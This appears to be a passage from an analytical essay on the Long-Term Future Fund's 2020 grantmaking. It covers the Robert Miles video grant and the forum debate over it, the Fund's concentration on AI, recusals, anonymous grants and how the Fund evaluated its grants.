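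That now looks less likely. In 2022 Seattle's voters chose ranked-choice voting over approval voting. In 2025 North Dakota banned approval voting, overriding Fargo's decision. St. Louis used approval voting again in its 2025 mayoral primary. Wage was right that the group could win local campaigns, but neither he nor Gleave discussed the risk that a state legislature would overturn the results.

### The case for Robert Miles

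Miles explains AI safety on his own YouTube channel and has appeared on Computerphile, a larger channel about computer science. The Fund first supported him in April 2019, with $39,000, and Habryka treated the new $60,000 mostly as a renewal. He liked that Miles presented alignment as a technical problem without bringing in politics. Miles also talked to researchers about which ideas needed better explanations, and he cared more about getting future researchers interested than about reaching the largest possible audience.

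Since the first grant, average views per video had risen from about 20,000 to more than 100,000. Habryka wrote that he would not be surprised if more than 15% of the people who had discovered AI alignment in the past year had done so through the channel. Nobody had counted these newcomers, and he was very unsure how much engagement the views represented.

Habryka's main worry was that the videos might make the field grow too quickly. He saw at least a 5% chance that it was harmful for the field to grow at that time. Rapid growth could make researchers harder to coordinate, popularise bad ideas, or attract too many people without the background or talent to contribute. He trusted Miles to change course if these problems arose.

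### Four videos a year

In a comment on the Long-Term Future Fund's copy of the report on the EA Forum, the user So-Low Growth asked whether the grant came with any requirements. The user enjoyed Miles's videos but noted that he had made only four or five in the past year and also had income from Patreon supporters. The user argued that if the Fund offered the $60,000 as a one-year job, it could surely find someone equally talented who would make many more videos.

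Vollmer replied that Miles had also made three videos for Computerphile, for a total of seven, and recorded a podcast of the Alignment Newsletter. So-Low Growth doubted that reading out a newsletter took much effort. Vollmer also feared that most YouTubers would distort the subject and do more harm than good.

Ben Pace, another commenter, argued that the audience was harder to replace than the presenter. A newcomer would need three to ten years to build one of that size, if they managed it at all. An established creator could switch to AI safety sooner but would risk losing viewers, and Pace guessed that this would cost $300,000 to $1 million a year at first. He also compared Miles with well-known explainers such as CGP Grey and Veritasium, who he thought normally made about ten main videos a year. Someone else pointed out that the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown had averaged closer to 20,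 and Pace accepted that Miles might have room to produce considerably more.

One reply put the channel's total at 500,000 views, or about 80,000 hours of viewing, compared with a median of 89 views for a YouTube video. Dividing the grant by those totals gives 12 cents per view, or 75 cents per hour. The figure for hours is probably too high, because it implies almost ten minutes per view. If people watch about a third of a video on average, Miles's videos would have to be nearly half an hour long, and most were shorter.

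The cost per view is only a rough guide for other reasons too. It divides a grant for the next year by the previous year's views. It leaves out Miles's Patreon income, which would raise the cost, and his media work for other organisations, which would reduce the share of the grant spent on videos. Most importantly, it counts every viewer equally, although Habryka's case depended on the few who might become researchers.

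### A real applicant or an ideal one

Another commenter objected to the comparison itself, arguing that the Fund should ask what would happen if it turned Miles down, not whether it could imagine a more productive version of him. Suppose his project is worth 8 units of good, an ideal video-maker's would be worth 12, and the best unfunded application is worth 5. A manager who rejects Miles for falling short of 12 ends up with 5, because the ideal video-maker hasn't applied. The commenter allowed one exception, which is that a mediocre project can do harm if it takes the place of a better one that would otherwise have come along.

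This is a good answer for a fund that chooses among the applications it receives, as this one did. It is weaker if the managers can recruit someone, and in the same report they said they were considering advertising for work they wanted to fund. It also doesn't answer So-Low Growth's first question, because the Fund could have supported Miles and asked him for more videos without finding an ideal applicant, although a quota might have hurt the quality that Habryka was paying for.

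So-Low Growth was "pretty convinced" by the end of the exchange. Gertler (2020) announced in *EA Forum Prize* that So-Low Growth and Pace had each won a $75 prize for the exchange.

### Miles after the grant

*Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025) provides the best later evidence on the videos. It compared the cost-effectiveness of AI safety channels and estimated that Miles's videos had cost about $1 million over ten years and attracted 31.6 million minutes of viewing, or about 32 minutes per dollar, compared with roughly 8 for buying YouTube advertisements. The cost was a guess based partly on about $300,000 from the Fund, and Miles had not yet confirmed the figures.

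Abramovitch also asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers. Everyone mentioned Miles first, and three people said they worked in the field because of his videos. A rival creator replied that Miles came to mind so easily because he had been the earliest. That may be true, but being early was part of what the Fund had paid for. The answers support Habryka's belief that the videos reached future researchers, but they can't confirm his 15% figure because they don't show how newcomers in 2020 found the subject.

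So-Low Growth's complaint about the pace also proved justified. Miles's channel went about a year and a half without a new full-length explainer, until one appeared in June 2024. In March 2023 the managers gave $54,962 for writers at AISafety.info, a website that answers newcomers' questions. They also continued to support Miles, giving him $121,575 later that year for a year of videos, podcasts and community-building.

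## Disagreements over how the Fund should choose and explain its grants

The disputes over MIRI and Robert Miles were about individual grants, but donors also had broader complaints, which EA Funds collected in a survey earlier in 2020 and summarised in the September report. Some donors had not expected so many grants for work on AI, some wanted more money to go to established institutions, and some asked how the managers handled conflicts of interest. The managers answered similar questions in the December session on the EA Forum, where they disagreed among themselves on several points.

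### AI's share of the money

| | April | September | Both reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants clearly about AI | $204,700 (37%) | $287,900 (73%) | $492,600 (52%) |
| The same, plus Jha and Rethink Priorities | $312,900 (57%) | $287,900 (73%) | $600,800 (63%) |
| The three main organisations in each report | $268,200 (49%) | $200,000 (51%) | $468,200 (49%) |

The April share depends on two grants that were only partly about AI. Jha planned to study long-term strategy as well as AI alignment, and Rethink Priorities was working on nuclear weapons as well as AI arms control.

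The managers stood by their AI grants, but EA Funds wanted donors to know what they were funding. Its website had suggested a default split among the funds, so people could donate to the Long-Term Future Fund without looking into it. EA Funds changed the site so that donors had to opt into each fund. It also promised an option for climate change, which many donors had expected the Fund to work on. By December, EA Funds had added a climate fund run by the charity Founders Pledge, and Vollmer had emailed the donors who complained to suggest that they switch.

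One commenter in the December session thought the Fund's web page was still misleading. Its opening sentence described grants to address global catastrophic risks, "especially" those from advanced AI and pandemics. Readers had to read about 1,500 more words to learn that the managers had prioritised AI so far and expected to continue. The commenter sorted the Fund's past grants by subject and found five for pandemics, worth $114,000, and about 19 times as much money for AI. Open Philanthropy, which also prioritised both risks, had spent only about $1.50 on AI for every dollar on biosecurity. Similarly, in the two 2020 reports, Taylor's antiviral study was the only grant wholly about pandemics, and AI received about 16 times as much.

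Vollmer replied that the page was for applicants as well as donors, and that playing down pandemics might further reduce the small number of applications on biological risks. A manager added that the opening sentence described the Fund's aims and would remain accurate if an excellent biosecurity group applied in the next round. These are good reasons to mention pandemics, but not to put the Fund's actual spending so far down the page. The commenter suggested wording that would have served both donors and applicants by stating that many grants had gone to AI and that the Fund welcomed a broader range of applications.

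The reason AI received so much is less clear. Gleave was about equally excited about extra work on AI and on biosecurity, which he considered more neglected. But the Fund received fewer biosecurity applications and accepted relatively few of them, partly because many applicants only wanted to raise awareness. One manager said scores varied more within fields than between them, which suggests that the managers didn't simply favour AI. The commenter pointed out that most of the managers had AI backgrounds, and doubted that the best biosecurity groups would apply to such a fund. The managers may also have found it easier to recognise a good AI proposal. The Fund could have tested this by publishing each field's application numbers and acceptance rate, and by asking biosecurity experts to score a sample of the rejected applications.

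In December 2023 the Fund's grantmaking team launched a separate fund focused solely on AI risks, according to the ARM Fund's *Grants*. The Long-Term Future Fund's successor is called the Transformative AI Fund, so its grants are unlikely to surprise its donors.

### Individuals or institutions

The donors who asked for more legible grants wanted to support work whose merit an outsider could check. Organisations already received about half the money in each report. Their share rises to 60% in April and 57% in September if Metaculus and the CaSPAR summer camp are counted as organisations.

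In a December 2020 review on LessWrong and the EA Forum, a pseudonymous donor who compared AI safety charities every year criticised the Fund's grants to large organisations. The reviewer argued that individual donors could already assess large organisations that advertised for donations, and that they gave to the Fund to reach projects they couldn't find themselves. By this argument, the Fund's grants to organisations were a mild "tax" on donors who would have chosen different organisations. The reviewer still considered most of the year's grants at least plausibly valuable and none totally egregious, and decided to donate to the Fund again because they knew of no other practical way for small donors to support small projects.

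The November round was closer to what the reviewer wanted. The managers gave 10 of its 11 grants to individuals, and the other, to CaSPAR, was about 6% of the money.

Habryka said in the Long-Term Future Fund's question session that the managers' quick process worked well for small projects, and for established organisations that other evaluators were already examining, but not for large organisations that nobody else had assessed. He didn't think the managers could check an organisation's work well enough to justify giving it $500,000 a year, and three grants of that size would have used up almost the whole budget. This reliance on other evaluators helps explain the grant to MIRI, which Open Philanthropy had already investigated. But an organisation that other funders have examined is also more likely to have received money from them, so a grant from the Fund makes less difference to it.

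The managers also disagreed about how much they should care whether donors could follow their reasoning. One commenter found the 2020 grants suspiciously easy to agree with. Several of the April 2019 grants had looked doubtful at the time but now seemed good, and the commenter worried that the managers had since been passing over projects that were hard to justify in public. Habryka agreed that there had been pressure towards lower-risk grants. He thought it had greatly reduced the Fund's expected value and said it was one reason he had become less engaged. He considered Alex Zhu's departure a particular loss in this respect.

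Gleave saw more value in legibility. He argued that organisations usually work better when others can hold them to account, and that donors reasonably give less when they know much less than the managers do. He also said that he voted on the Fund's grants much as he would have spent his own donations, so he may not have felt the pressure that Habryka described. According to another answer from the Fund's side, complaints about too much risk were about twice as common as complaints about too little. That doesn't show which side was right, since people can easily object to a strange grant they have read about but rarely hear of a good project the managers rejected.

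EA Funds considered creating a separate fund for donors who wanted legible grants. It would mainly support organisations that Open Philanthropy already financed. Vollmer hoped this would free the existing fund to rely more on the managers' judgement. One commenter feared that the new fund could mislead donors, because Open Philanthropy might respond by giving the same organisations less. Vollmer proposed explaining this openly to donors, which would avoid misleading them but might leave them wondering what their money was adding.

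### Working alone

The managers also disagreed about grants to individuals for long-term independent research. Gleave wanted a convincing reason why an applicant couldn't join an organisation, where they would have mentors and more structure. He estimated that most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10–30% a year while still training new staff properly. Grants to individuals could support talented people until the organisations had room for them. He guessed that the organisations would catch up with the supply of researchers in three to seven years, and expected the share of grants to individuals to fall.

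Bergal was more enthusiastic about independent work, partly because there were too few jobs for everyone who could do well in them. Habryka thought that research on the long-term future suited people working alone or in small teams, especially now that they could share ideas on sites like the EA Forum. Some managers also worried about bad incentives in established organisations, particularly universities. A commenter added that the founders of the existing safety organisations had worked without mentors in the field. Their example shows that a few people can succeed this way, but it is weak evidence about how the typical applicant would do.

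The case of Joe Collman, who was studying AI safety via debate, tested Gleave's standard. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) reported a further $35,000 for him. Gleave credited Collman with several valuable insights, including a new problem with debate, but was hesitant because the earlier grants had still produced little finished research. He gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because the research was ambitious, and planned to put more weight on concrete output next time. One case can't settle the disagreement. To do that, the Fund would need to compare independent researchers with similar applicants who joined organisations, and follow both groups for several years.

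### Personal ties

Two grants in the September report led to recusals, Gleave's over CHAI and Bergal's over AI Impacts. They were the two largest grants in the report and made up 38% of the total granted.

A recusal stops a manager from voting for a grant, but the others still know they are judging a colleague's workplace. It also excludes the person who knows the applicant best. Gleave could have told the others a great deal about CHAI. Without him, Habryka had to make the case for the centre while unsure about its future impact. Nothing suggests that either recusal was a formality, and both organisations had good arguments in their favour. But without the scores, donors couldn't see whether the remaining managers had been unusually generous.

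In September EA Funds said it was developing a conflict-of-interest policy, with stricter rules for grants to people the managers knew personally. Vollmer had not published an updated policy by December. He said that the conflicts donors had seen in some 2019 grants either didn't exist or had been handled properly, but he recalled one possible conflict that the managers might not have handled well. He preferred safeguards that kept personal ties from affecting decisions, rather than a ban on every grant with such a tie.

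Habryka considered the managers' wide networks one of the Fund's strengths, because the managers could quickly get good references for people with no track record. In a field this small, those networks were bound to include some applicants, so a ban on funding acquaintances would have excluded many of the people the managers were best able to judge. A loose rule, however, would have made it easier to fund friends.

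The managers continued to use recusals. According to EA Funds' May 2021 report, Evan Hubinger, a guest manager, took no part in the vote or final discussion on funding Adam Shimi, a researcher he was informally mentoring. An outside review of grants with such ties would have been better evidence than the recusal notes. One manager suggested in December that the Fund should select some grants for evaluation because they involved such ties.

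### What the survey measured

EA Funds also asked donors to rate, from 1 to 10, how likely they were to recommend the Fund to a friend or colleague. The average was 6.5, which EA Funds called "a relatively low Net Promoter score".

Two groups of donors can have the same average rating but different Net Promoter scores. The standard Net Promoter score uses a scale from 0 to 10 and subtracts the percentage of people who answer 6 or lower from the percentage who answer 9 or 10. If half the donors answered 10 and the other half were very unhappy and answered 3, the average would be 6.5 and the Net Promoter score would be 0. If the donors were lukewarm but fairly united, with half answering 7 and half answering 6, the average would still be 6.5 but the score would be −50.

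The question was also a poor measure of satisfaction. Some donors liked the Fund but gave it a low mark because their friends weren't interested in longtermism. EA Funds planned to ask donors more directly what they themselves thought.

### Shorter write-ups and private grants

Habryka's write-ups had become shorter before the April report. In January 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund published brief explanations of its November 2019 grants, and Habryka planned to publish more detailed ones a few weeks later. He had still not done so by April, when he put the chance of longer write-ups at 40%. These arguably came in September, since he wrote much more about CHAI then than he had about any April grant.

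In April he had also written that he hoped to explain why he was less excited about the Fund. When a commenter asked about this in December, he said he wanted a few more days to write a good answer. Asked again later, he said he had written a long "rant" and shared it internally, but had given up editing it for publication because the Fund kept changing. By then he was more excited about the Fund than he had been in a long time. Donors knew that a leading manager had doubts but, apart from his remark about risk, had heard little about why.

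Other people thought the reports might contain too much detail, which could deter applicants who didn't want a public description of their grant. In its November report, the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) responded to this feedback by offering to refer such people to private donors. It also made its first anonymous grant, of up to $40,000, to a doctoral student whose low university salary was interfering with their research.

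All the managers supported the grant and none had a conflict of interest. They also asked Rohin Shah, who had no position at the Fund, to review it. Shah thought it was clearly good enough, though he saw a small risk that the student would leave safety research after graduating. Shah was a sensible choice, though he and Gleave had both been at CHAI. The charity reviewer who called the organisational grants a tax was confident that this grant was good, but worried that anonymous grants made it harder for donors to oversee the managers.

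The managers could withhold a grantee's name and still explain their reasoning. In the May 2021 report, Gleave described another anonymous grant, to a doctoral student at Oxford. He estimated that an extra $20,000 a year would let such a student do two to eight more hours of productive work a week, at a cost of $50 to $200 an hour. He said he would be very excited to pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time, but leaned against paying $200. Without the student's name, readers could dispute this calculation but couldn't check how capable the student was.

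By the July 2021 report, public write-ups had become optional for grantees. Bergal and colleagues still published many detailed ones, but the report was substantially delayed. The Fund expected to spend $3–8 million in 2021, up from $1.4 million in 2020, so the managers also had many more grants to explain. Making write-ups optional probably encouraged some people to apply, but it also made the published grants a less reliable sample of the Fund's decisions.

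### Checking the results

In 2020 every grantee had to report how they had spent the money, but the managers evaluated past work in detail only when someone applied for a renewal. They reviewed other grants informally, mostly those that had been controversial or had turned out especially well or badly. Many grants were too small to justify a full evaluation. One manager proposed studying a sample that included grants the managers had disagreed about, to improve their decisions, and grants that had worried donors, to hold themselves accountable.

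The lack of formal forecasts made this harder. Habryka objected to making them mainly because five managers would take too long to agree on what to predict. A commenter answered that they didn't have to agree, since each could forecast whichever questions seemed useful. Vollmer suggested predicting whether a trusted person outside the Fund would rate a grant at least 7 out of 10 a year later. Such a forecast would take minutes to make and would have shown whether the managers were overconfident, though one year is too short to judge a project that might take ten years to pay off.

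One manager wanted to look back at grants that the managers had scored very differently, to see whether the voting system should rely more on consensus or back anything that one person was excited about. The results, if published, would have been useful evidence in the argument over risk.

The Fund published some later checks. Habryka reassessed the grants to Turner in 2023, and Bergal wrote about her time as chair the same year. In September 2022, the Fund added a note to its July 2021 report saying that Dan Hendrycks had not taken a $10,000 grant for a competition to build better measures of happiness. But in a later forum exchange, after money for AI safety had become scarcer, a Fund representative agreed that the Fund needed more public evaluations. It had commissioned some, been unhappy with the results and was looking for a better approach. A critic in the same exchange had found grantees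 who produced very little, including video creators and independent researchers. The representative asked for the list so that the Fund could compare it with its private progress reports.

Some of the most useful evidence came from outside the Fund, including Abramovitch and Chen's 2025 study of AI safety videos, which estimated a cost for Miles's work that the Fund's own reports had never estimated. The Fund has since closed, but a full evaluation of its grants could still help donors to the Transformative AI Fund if the new managers choose projects in a similar way. The old managers' scores and the grantees' progress reports would be the best place to start.
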